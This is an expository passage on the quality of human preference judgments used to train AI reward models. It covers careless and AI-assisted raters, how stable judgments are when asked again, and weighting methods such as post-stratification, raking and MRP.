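Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on simulated response times, generated so that quicker choices signaled stronger preferences. It needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match ordinary Bradley-Terry training. It did poorly with real response times from the 227 crowdworkers behind a dataset called MultiPref, and the researchers suspect that extra questions about each pair obscured the link between speed and preference strength. Ranking the comparisons by how much four raters agreed worked better, and raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points.

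The real data therefore don't support treating fast votes as strong preferences, but a developer who deletes the fastest votes may still be deleting the clearest ones. Comparing each rater with the others helps show why the rater is fast. If a rater's fast votes fall mostly on pairs where nearly everyone agrees, and match the majority there, the rater probably finds those pairs easy. A rater who is just as fast on pairs that divide everyone else probably isn't reading them.

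### AI assistants and automated agents

A rater can now pass most of these checks by having an AI answer. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who ask a chatbot for help, people who give an AI agent a survey link and let it complete the survey, and agents that have accounts on a platform and take surveys without any human involvement.

In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent that gave coherent survey answers and passed his attention checks. He called the technology a potentially existential threat to online surveys, and 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* spread the warning. Rothschild and colleagues reply that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a credible account on a platform that tracks its members. One member of the group works for Prolific, and another has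 advised it.

Two studies from 2026 measured how common agents are. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms and flagged 11% to 16% of those on Amazon's Mechanical Turk as agents, compared with at most 1% elsewhere. Most of the flagged responses looked like they came from old-fashioned scripts. Differences in quality between human respondents on different kinds of platform mattered several times more than agents did.

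Prolific funded that study and built its detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* quotes Westwood's objection that outsiders can't check the tool. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4%, so the platforms where the tool flagged 1% or less may have had no agents. The trial included only five kinds of agent, so the tool may miss others.

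Using the five tests that worked best, Zhang and colleagues flagged 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The Prolific rate wasn't significantly different from the in-person rate. Some of those flagged on other platforms may have been people who pasted text or looked things up. One AI agent, whose designer knew all the tests, escaped detection, but it cost \$6.23 per survey to run and the survey paid only \$1. Cheaper models could make such an agent profitable.

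People who ask a chatbot for help are probably more common than agents. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at nearly a third in text-heavy crowd work. In a pilot described by *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, which is suspicious but doesn't prove AI use.

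Platforms have responded with stricter entry requirements and more monitoring. *AI agent debate*, by Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, lists identity checks, more than 50 screening checks and, since February 2026, software that monitors for non-human behaviour. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* mentions a check on written answers, released in May 2025. That check doesn't help with most preference data, because a rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better submits only a click. Asking raters for a short reason gives the check text to examine, but it also makes the task longer and might tempt more people to use AI.

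AI judgments are a danger for training because they look like good data. A chatbot gets known-answer items right and answers repeated items consistently, so selecting raters by these checks may favour those who use a chatbot. Suppose people choose the longer of two answers 55% of the time and a chatbot does so 75% of the time. If the chatbot supplies 10% of the judgments, 57% of all judgments will favour the longer answer.

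The damage is greater when developers use the votes to approve an AI judge. If a judge agrees with people 65% of the time, but a fifth of the raters copy their verdicts from that same model, its measured agreement will be 72%, because the developer is partly comparing the judge with itself.

### Preventing low effort or removing raters

Satisficing depends on the task's difficulty and the rater's ability and motivation, so a developer can try to change these before removing any raters. Shorter answers and narrower questions make the task easier, and matching raters to subjects they know raises their ability. Shorter sessions may help raters who tire, but the emissions task had only ten tables, too few to test this.

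Evidence on whether pay improves raters' work is mixed. Beck and colleagues cite some studies in which performance pay increased engagement and others in which it had no effect, and higher fixed pay hasn't consistently improved labels. Their own bonus may have failed because it was small, or because participants were already doing their best on a task that was too hard for them. Many crowdworkers earn less than the minimum wage, which is reason enough to pay them more, but doing so may not improve the data. In a registered trial, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, researchers plan to vary base pay among about 4,000 participants and measure how many use AI.

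Paying for a better source of raters has clearer support. Gordon and colleagues found that platforms which recruit and manage their own members cost the most per response but the least per response of acceptable quality. Prompts to slow down are less promising. They did not reduce order effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, but those participants may not have been careless to begin with, and a delay might do more for raters who would otherwise click without reading.

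Removing responses from AI agents is easy to justify, because agents don't belong to the target population. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

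Careless people belong to the target population, so removing them changes who is represented. Suppose a minimum response time removes 15% of raters, who chose the longer answer 65% of the time, while the rest chose it 55% of the time. The overall rate of choosing the longer answer drops from 56.5% to 55%. The new figure is better if the removed raters weren't reading, but if they were fast readers who like thorough answers, the developer has introduced a bias of 1.5 points.

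Accuracy cutoffs also exclude some groups more than others. In the emissions experiment, men were more accurate than women, people aged 35 to 54 were more accurate than younger people, and Black participants were less accurate than Asian American participants. A strict cutoff would have changed the sample's mix of gender, age and race. It would also have raised the share of people who distrust AI, and they may judge a chatbot's answers more harshly.

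A developer can limit this damage by setting the cutoffs before seeing which model wins, and by replacing each rater it removes with someone from the same group. It can also discard only some of a rater's judgments. If a rater passes every check on software but fails those on tax law, the developer can keep the software judgments and send the tax questions to someone who knows the subject.

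## Testing whether a judgment is stable when asked again

A rater can pass every attention check, read both answers in full, and still choose differently when asked again a week later. Reward models are trained as if each choice were evidence of a preference, but a rater who could as easily have chosen the other answer may not have one. Most preference data contain only one judgment per rater on each pair, so developers can't see how often raters would change their choices.

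### Answers without opinions

Political scientists found this problem in election surveys, where interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Philip Converse reported in 1964 that, on a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, while 10 in 20 would have done so if everyone had picked a side at random. If everyone either held a firm opinion or picked at random, only about 30% held an opinion. Converse later called the other answers *non-attitudes*, meaning answers from people who have no opinion on the matter but give one because they were asked.

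The third interview helped Converse rule out the possibility that answers varied because people had been changing their minds over the years. People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did, whereas the 1958 answers should have predicted better if minds had been changing. The result is what we would expect if some people never changed and the rest answered at random. This pattern fit the answers almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, on which fewer than one American in five seemed to hold a real opinion. It fit less closely for other questions, where a few people probably had changed their minds.

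Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that people's opinions were stable and their answers changed because the questions were vague. Zaller and Feldman (1987) explored a different explanation in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*. In a national telephone survey on government services, aid to Black Americans and a guaranteed standard of living, they used open questions to ask people what was going through their minds, then repeated the survey a month later. Respondents who talked before choosing an answer made about four relevant comments per question, and even the least informed usually made one or two. Over the two interviews, about two-thirds gave reasons on both sides of an issue.

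So most people had thoughts about the issue, but those thoughts conflicted. Someone may resent both undeserved wealth and people who refuse to work, so their support for guaranteed incomes depends on which thought comes up first. The request to talk may also have raised some of these doubts. Zaller and Feldman (1992) generalized this in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, proposing that most people are conflicted over most political issues and answer from whatever ideas are uppermost in their minds at that moment.

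Psychologists call the result a *constructed preference*, which a person puts together while answering instead of retrieving from memory. Paul Slovic wrote about the idea in 1995. Decades earlier, he had helped show that people will choose one option over another and then give the rejected option a higher score. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference carries some information, because it reflects considerations the person cares about.

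| Why judgments conflict | The same rater, asked again | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Repeats the earlier answer about as often as chance would | Occurs even when the rater reads carefully |
| Constructed preference | Often repeats it, but less often if the wording or context changes | The rater can give good reasons for either answer |
| Inattention | Repeats it if a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, leads to the same place | Mistakes on items with known answers |
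| Real disagreement | Repeats it | Other raters keep choosing the opposite |
| Change of mind | Repeats it up to some point, then settles on a new answer | Often follows new information |

### Repeated ratings in two AI datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgments in two existing datasets. Participants in PRISM scored chatbot answers, and 100 raters in PluriHarms scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. To find near-repeats, the researchers used a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They paired requests that the same rater had seen if the lists had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent,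 as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

Both rates include differences that raters had good reason to make. In 71 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs, the participant was scoring two different answers to the same prompt, and only the other 65 pairs repeated both the prompt and the answer. An appendix gives a much higher PRISM rate at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. Participants usually scored four answers to the same prompt, so a pool that large probably consists mainly of different answers to one question.

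The PluriHarms comparisons come from just seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be equivalent, but in the other four, one request was worse. In one pair, for example, one request was for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and the other added the injuries and the cat's decline. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, as a careful rater should.

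The three pairs that a single researcher judged equivalent are a fairer test. On these pairs, 29% of raters' score differences exceeded 15 points and 17% exceeded 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for help raising a reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown. The rater seems to have formed these preferences from the wording, though someone who knows little about reactors might have seen the second request as ordinary engineering.

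In the 44 clearest cases, a PRISM participant scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt twice, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points. The average difference was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by what they thought had gone wrong.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
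| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so the cases can't show how often people contradict themselves. The 44 might come from 60 identical repeats or from 600. The classification also depends on the researchers' opinion of whether anyone could have a preference about the text. They classified all 18 cases about greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 about opinions, values or writing tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as support for their categories, but they considered the type of content when classifying the cases. Even a greeting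 can get different scores for a reason. If participants scored it relative to other models' replies, it might get 10 next to a warmer greeting and 100 next to a rude one.

### Removing inconsistent raters

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels by drawing five raters at a time, and counted a request as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. When they kept only the more consistent raters, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of requests, which is the PluriHarms result most relevant to training. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average than the other half's.

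However, "consistent" here means giving similar scores to different requests on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than giving the same answer twice. For each rater and theme, the researchers divided the variation in scores across requests by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. By this measure, a rater who gives 20 to a request for safety advice and 95 to a request for self-harm methods looks less consistent than one who gives every self-harm request a 90, although the first may have read more carefully. The scale could also partly explain the link with strictness, since scores close to 100 have little room to vary.

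The 18.6% also needs a baseline. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts would flip if they kept a random half of the raters. Some would, because two panels of five will often disagree about a borderline request. In their appendix, they count 17 flipped verdicts with the consistent half and 11 with the inconsistent half, but they don't show how these lead to 18.6%. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves a reward model. A developer who wanted to try it could not recruit consistent raters by selecting for age, education, politics or other traits, because these explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

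Noise models can account for some inconsistency without new categories. The Bradley-Terry formula already allows choices to vary, and developers can add terms for erratic raters and difficult items. Ghafouri and colleagues think that if someone picks answer A on 75% of occasions, it is defensible to train on that as a weak preference. But they argue that a single noise term lumps together problems with different remedies, since developers should discard a judgment when the rater has no opinion but fix the wording when the opinion depends on it. They add that standard noise models treat errors as evenly scattered, whereas the inconsistent raters in PluriHarms leaned toward calling requests harmless.

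The argument about remedies is the stronger one. If every rater judges every pair only once, no noise model can distinguish between a rater who would change her answer tomorrow and one who firmly disagrees with the others. The leaning is less of a problem, because a term for each rater's strictness could account for much of it.

Ghafouri and colleagues also reject carelessness as the explanation, because the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks. But careless raters can pass such checks, and the participant who gave 47 to a reply that only repeated the question probably hadn't read it. Carelessness is therefore still a plausible cause of some of the other inconsistencies.

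### Moral choices about kidneys

Studies that plan their repeated questions in advance give more reliable estimates of stability. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six choices appeared in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

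In the larger of two experiments, 52 participants departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time on the three easy choices and 12% to 14% of the time on the three controversial ones. (The abstract gives 10% to 18% for controversial choices across both experiments.) Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six choices.

These percentages understate how often people change their answers between one occasion and another, because they count departures from each person's usual answer. Someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time will give different answers on 24% of pairs of occasions. For comparison, raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* switched on 32% of repeated chatbot comparisons. The kidney choices were still far from random, since someone who flipped a coin 20 times would depart from their most common result on about 41% of the flips.

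Carelessness doesn't explain the changes well. On one controversial choice, people took an average of 13.7 seconds to give their unusual answer and 9.1 seconds to give their usual one. They could also go back when asked to confirm each decision, but did so in fewer than 2% of cases. Answers were less stable when people's other choices implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. This fits the idea that people build their preferences from competing considerations, which almost balance in these cases.

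In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated choices 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Each person's models from different sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). By Converse's reasoning, purely random answers would show no such decline, so some people's standards probably shifted.

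Even then, it is hard to know which answers a developer should use. Participants with more stable answers tended to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early choices better, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right and that researchers also need people's reasons.

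Instability made people harder to predict. The researchers trained small neural networks on individual participants' choices, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable. Some of that gap is unavoidable. If a person departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, even a model that always predicts her usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time. But for the least stable group, networks trained on one session also tended to become less accurate as participants made more choices, a trend that was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions.

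Both studies asked members of the public about imaginary patients over days or weeks, and many participants dropped out of both. In the larger study, only a third of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks completed three sessions. Those who stayed may have been more conscientious than those who left, so the true rates of change could be higher.

### Separating the sources of disagreement

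To act on unstable judgments, a developer needs to know how much of the disagreement comes from the items, the raters and the moment. The model by Chew and colleagues has terms for the item's difficulty, the rater's stable tendency and situational noise. In the version for subjective tasks, the true value for rater $i$ and item $j$ is

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the interpretation people share and $\delta_{ij}$ is this rater's lasting departure from it. If such departures follow a pattern, some pairs of raters will regularly accept each other's judgments while other pairs don't. Chew and colleagues call this *relational alignment*.

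They looked for all four components in a dataset called VariErr. Four raters had labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had written a reason for each label. Two months later, the same raters judged whether each label and reason made sense without knowing whose it was, so they could reject their own earlier work.

The results depended on what counted as an error. When Chew and colleagues compared labels with the consensus, the odds of an error were nine times as high on ambiguous items. They also checked labels against each rater's own later verdict, and found that how often raters rejected their own labels varied little between items but widely between raters. Raters were slightly less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, so many seem to have had a definite reading that they still held two months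 later.

Across all the verdicts, a typical label had about a 90% chance of acceptance. The table shows how much each source moved that chance, as a standard deviation in log-odds. Starting from 90%, an increase of one unit would give 96% and a decrease of one unit would give 77%.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| How strict the person judging was | 1.08 |
| The item | 0.97 |
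| The pairing of labeller and judge (relational alignment) | 0.48 |
| Who wrote the label | 0.13 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement in this dataset mostly reflects stable differences between people rather than shared confusion, but the evidence is thin. Four raters are too few to estimate how much raters in general differ, and the items mattered nearly as much as the raters. The researchers also used the raters' own labels to identify ambiguous items, so their method produces part of the link between ambiguity and disagreement. They also note that two raters may accept each other's judgments because they use the same shortcut, not because they share a considered view.

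### When averaging helps

*Test-retest reliability* is the correlation between the same raters' judgments of the same items on two occasions. It can be high even when raters disagree with one another, because a strict rater is usually strict both times. In that case, the raters probably hold different opinions or read the question differently. If individual raters change their own answers between occasions, they have less of a stable opinion to measure.

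The usual cure for noisy judgments is to average several raters. If a single judgment has a reliability of 0.5, the Spearman-Brown formula gives an average of four a reliability of

$$\frac{4 \times 0.5}{1 + 3 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

Averaging leaves the variance from real differences between items at 0.5 and cuts the error variance to a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.125. Real differences then account for 0.5 / 0.625, or 0.8, of the total variance.

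Averaging raters' judgments reduces all of their error only if the errors are independent. Suppose half the error comes from something all raters share, such as being impressed by a confident tone. Averaging four raters then reduces only the other half, from 0.25 to about 0.06, and the reliability is 0.5 / 0.81, or 0.62. Adding more raters could not raise it above 0.67.

The developer would not notice the problem, because shared errors make raters agree. Two raters' judgments would correlate at 0.75, which the developer would take as the reliability of one judgment, and the formula would then give a reliability of 0.92 for the average of four. Asking the same people again wouldn't expose the error either, because a confident tone would probably impress them the second time too.

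### A cheap test for preference data

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving raters 5% to 8% of their items a second time, in a later session if possible and otherwise after at least 20 other items. They estimate that this adds 5% to 10% to the cost. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats to assess an individual rater, which is too many if each rater makes only 50 judgments. In that case, a developer can instead use the repeats to compare how stable judgments are across kinds of question.

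In the running example, each of the 400 raters could judge three pairs again a few days later. That adds 1,200 judgments, or 6%, and costs \$600 at \$0.50 each. If the developer divides them equally among factual accuracy, tone, politics and harm, each topic gets 300 repeats. If 70% of the repeated choices on a topic matched the originals, the margin of error would be about 5 points. That is precise enough to show whether people are firm about accuracy but waver about politics.

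The developer can test the wording at the same time by rewording the question in a randomly chosen half of the repeats. The new version must keep the same meaning. "Does this response assist the user effectively?" can replace "Is this response helpful?", but changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" adds a second criterion. If raters repeat their choice 75% of the time with the original wording and 65% with the new one, the rewording accounts for about ten points of the instability, give or take five, and the other 25 points would have occurred without it.

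Some raters won't come back, as the kidney studies show, so the developer should compare the first-round choices of those who return with those of raters who don't. Asking a few of the returning raters a third time would also help distinguish people who changed their minds from people who waver.

### What to do with unstable items

Dropping unstable items makes sense when nobody has a reason to care about them, as with a routine reply to "Hello", but it is a poor way to treat contested questions. In the kidney studies, the unstable choices were the hard ones. A developer who dropped them would be left with cases on which almost everyone agrees, and the model would have to handle hard cases without having been trained on any.

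Down-weighting is milder but also changes the result. For example, among 20 people judging a pair, eight might firmly prefer A, two might firmly prefer B, and ten might have no opinion and split evenly.

| Weight of the ten without an opinion | Share for A | Score gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 65% | 0.6 |
| Half | 70% | 0.8 |
| None | 80% | 1.4 |

The first row describes everyone, including the half who would be content with either answer. The last row describes only the people who have an opinion. A developer choosing a chatbot's default answer may want those people to decide. A developer who wants to know how much the public would mind the other answer should keep the full weights.

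A developer can also train the model to reflect the uncertainty in human judgments. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning language models brought their decisions about kidneys closer to human ones and made them express indecision more often, but they still misjudged when indecision was appropriate. It suggests training models to match the full spread of human choices in each case instead of a single answer. Developers can also record indecision directly. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) studied it in kidney choices because earlier research had focused on strict preferences. If 55% of people favour one patient and many of them waver, a model describes their judgments better by reporting a close call than by picking one patient.

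The most expensive option is to ask people again after they have learned about the question and discussed it. Ghafouri and colleagues think genuine but unsettled preferences may become stable this way. Political scientists have tried something similar with *deliberative polls*, which James Fishkin proposed in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, have them talk in moderated small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. At the first one, in Manchester in 1994, about 300 people spent a weekend discussing crime. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%.

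A shift that large suggests first answers can be a poor guide to what people think once they know more. Testing whether the new answers are more stable would take another survey some time after the event. The organisers' choice of briefing material and experts can also push opinions in one direction, and participants may go along with their group.

No developer could brief participants and have them discuss each of 5,000 pairs of answers. Doing so is more realistic for a few dozen questions that affect many pairs, such as whether a chatbot should help an adult who knows the dangers of a recreational drug and wants to take it anyway. The developer should ask the participants the same questions again a month later, and ask a comparison group on the same dates without any briefing or discussion. If the first group's answers stay stable and the comparison group's keep changing, deliberation has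 probably helped people form an opinion.

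## Adjusting the data after collection

A developer may discover only after collecting its data that too many raters were young, or that some score every answer above 80. Asking everyone again costs as much as the first round, so it is cheaper to keep the judgments and change how much each one counts, or to correct for how each rater uses the scale.

### Weighting groups to match a population

*Post-stratification* sorts raters into groups and weights each group by its share of the target population divided by its share of the raters. Suppose two groups each make up half the population, but group A supplies two-thirds of the raters and group B one-third. The weights are 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5 for B. If A's raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time and B's 45%, the raw result is 55% and the weighted result is 52.5%.

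The weighted figure is right only if, within each group, the people who took part answer like those who did not. Suppose the members of group B who never sign up for rating work, who are nearly all of the group, would choose the longer answer only 35% of the time. The true figure would then be about 47.5%, and weighting would have removed only a third of the error. The Census Household Pulse's weighted vaccination figures had the same problem. Weighting helps most when the groups differ both in how readily they take part and in how they answer.

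The population shares used for weighting have to describe the population the survey is meant to represent. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed people who use AI, who are younger and more educated than other adults. Weighting the sample to match all adults would have added bias by making it look more like people who don't use AI. No census counts AI users, so the researchers had to estimate some of the shares. For industry, they multiplied each sector's share of employed people by the rate at which its workers use generative AI.

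Post-stratification also needs the population share of every combination of traits. A developer may know how many people are over 50 and how many have a degree, but not how many are both. *Raking*, a related method, needs only the separate totals. The developer weights the raters to match the age totals, then adjusts those weights to match the education totals, which slightly disturbs the age match, and repeats the two steps until both fit. Suppose half the population is 50 or over and 40% have a degree. For 400 raters, the result might be:

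| Group | Raters | Weighted number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 160 | 70 | 0.44 |
| Under 50, no degree | 120 | 130 | 1.08 |
| 50 or over, degree | 80 | 90 | 1.12 |
| 50 or over, no degree | 40 | 110 | 2.76 |

The weighted raters now match the population on age and on education, but they may not match it on combinations of the two. Older people without a degree make up 28% of the weighted raters. They could be 35% of the population with the same age and education totals, so the developer would not see the error by checking those totals.

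### What weighting costs

Unequal weights make a result less precise, because it depends more heavily on a few people. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a simple approximation for the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \text{CV}^2}$$

Here CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. With weights of 0.75 for two-thirds of the judgments and 1.5 for the rest, the average is 1 and CV² is 0.125, so 20,000 judgments count as about 17,800. With the raked weights in the table, they would count as about 13,900. This loss is in addition to the one from having each rater make 50 judgments.

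In the two-group example, weighting moves the result by 2.5 points. If that shift corrects a real bias, it removes 6.25 of squared bias from the mean squared error and adds very little variance when there are thousands of judgments. With fewer than about 50 independent judgments, the added variance would outweigh the gain. To limit this variance, survey researchers often cap very large weights and accept some bias.

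### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

*Multilevel regression with post-stratification* (MRP) replaces the weights with a prediction. The developer fits a model that predicts judgments from raters' traits. The developer then uses the model to predict the average judgment for every combination of traits, including those with very few raters, and averages the predictions according to each combination's share of the population.

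The model copes with small groups through *partial pooling*, which pulls each group's estimate toward the overall average. The group's own result gets the weight

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

where $\tau^2$ is how much groups really vary and $V$ is the chance variance of this group's result. Suppose the overall rate of choosing the longer answer is 55%, groups typically differ from it by 5 points, and one group chose the longer answer 70% of the time. If that 70% comes from 40 independent judgments, its chance error is about 8 points, ω is 0.28, and the estimate is 59%. With 400 judgments the estimate would be 67%.

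In *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026) compared MRP and raking on a survey that recruited respondents through Twitter. Of 4,364 women married to men, 46% had kept their surname. Adjusting the sample to match the US population on age, education, state and decade of marriage lowered the estimate to 29% with MRP and 26% with raking. Some raking weights were above 30, so one woman could count as much as 30 typical respondents. The standard error was 2.1 percentage points for raking and 1.6 for MRP.

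MRP did worse than raking on the combinations of education and decade of marriage. It left them noticeably unbalanced, while raking happened to balance them even though it adjusted only for the separate totals. Both methods assume that women of the same age, education, state and decade of marriage make the same choice whether or not they answer surveys on Twitter. The two adjusted figures agree fairly well, but they would agree even if this assumption were false.

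### When each pair has only four judgments

Weights suit surveys because a survey usually estimates a few averages from all its respondents. A preference dataset has thousands of pairs with only three or four judgments each, so many pairs may have no rater from a given group. If group B supplies a third of the raters and the developer randomly assigns four raters to each pair, about 20% of pairs get no rater from B, and weighting cannot recover B's view on those pairs. If B supplies only 3% of the raters, that share rises to 89%.

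Pairs that do include the group have a different problem. When only one of a pair's four raters comes from group B, matching the population means giving that person half the total weight, so a careless answer from them counts as much as the other three raters' answers combined.

A developer who wants a reward model rather than a label for each pair can avoid some of this by multiplying each judgment's training loss by the rater's weight. The reward model learns from features that many pairs share, so group B's judgments on other long answers can affect how it scores this one. The model still learns only one score per answer for everyone.

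MRP's pooling goes further by estimating how groups differ and applying that difference to pairs a group never rated. Suppose that, for some pair, the model estimates group A's gap in favour of the longer answer at 0.5, and it estimates from other pairs that group B's gap is usually 0.8 lower. It would then predict that 62% of A and 43% of B prefer the longer answer, or 52% of the population, even if all four raters came from A. This works if B's distaste for length on other pairs carries over to this one, which it may not if those pairs were about recipes and this one is about a medical diagnosis.

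### Copying the judgments of missing raters

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether post-stratification improves a trained model. Their method, PAIR, copies each judgment in proportion to its weight. Multiplying the weights 0.75 and 1.5 by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so each judgment from the over-represented group appears once and each judgment from the other group appears twice. Most training software can use the resulting dataset without modification.

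The test used simulated raters. For each of 3,000 tweets from the experiment by Kern and colleagues, the researchers calculated what share of 12 real judgments were "offensive". They then defined a population in which each person's chance of calling the tweet offensive differed from that share by 5 to 30 percentage points, lower for half the people and higher for the other half. They built four versions of the data from this population.

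| Dataset | Less sensitive raters per tweet | More sensitive raters per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each copied once |

They trained text classifiers on each version and measured *calibration* as the average distance between the probability a model gave for "offensive" and the share of people who had called the tweet offensive. The models trained on unbalanced data became worse calibrated as the two groups' judgments grew further apart. The PAIR models stayed about as well calibrated as those trained on representative data. Accuracy at sorting tweets into offensive and inoffensive hardly differed between versions, probably because a shift from 80% to 70% doesn't change a tweet's label. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss the poor calibration.

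PAIR did not clearly help with hate speech, which accounted for only 16.7% of judgments. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to its rarity and the design of the simulation. The design probably contributed. If 5% of people call a tweet hateful and the simulation moves the two groups 20 points in opposite directions from that rate, the less sensitive group stops at 0% while the other rises to 25%. The average becomes 12.5%, but the test still used 5% as the right answer, so even representative data trained the models toward the wrong rate. On tweets that divided people fairly evenly, where this can't happen, PAIR seemed to help with both labels.

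In this simulation, group membership explains every systematic difference between raters, so the assumption behind weighting is true by construction. The result shows that when the assumption holds, the benefit of the adjustment carries over to the trained model. It doesn't show how often the assumption holds for real raters, and the task was classifying tweets, not choosing between chatbot answers. The copied judgments also add no information. By Kish's formula, the 12 judgments per tweet in the adjusted data have an effective sample size of 8, so treating them as 12 makes the reported margin of error too small.

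### A leaderboard weighted to the census

HUMAINE applies MRP's approach to a ranking of chatbots. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, their employer. Participants chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities. The researchers recruited similar numbers from each of 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. This gives small groups enough data to study but makes the raw average unrepresentative.

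Their model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to allow ties:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}$$

Here η is A's advantage over B, and ν sets how common ties are. Each chatbot has a basic skill plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Partial pooling keeps the adjustments small unless the data support large ones. To get the published ranking, the researchers average each chatbot's adjustments, weighted by census shares, and add the result to its basic skill.

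Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Petrova and colleagues don't publish an unweighted ranking, so it is unclear what the weighting changed. *HUMAINE* (2025), an article about an earlier release, reported that differences between groups were too small to fundamentally alter the top of the ranking.

Model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 or over, and in the United Kingdom it fell from second to tenth. Some of this variation must be chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But chance affects all three kinds of group, so it doesn't readily explain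 why age stands out.

Weighting people can't correct for conversations that never tested the quality being judged. Participants declared a tie in 10% of overall verdicts but in 65% of verdicts on trust, ethics and safety. They chose their own topics, and 71.5% of conversations were requests for information, so many conversations may never have raised safety. These ties may mean that the models are equally safe, or that participants saw nothing to judge. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing such qualities with scenarios designed to bring them out.

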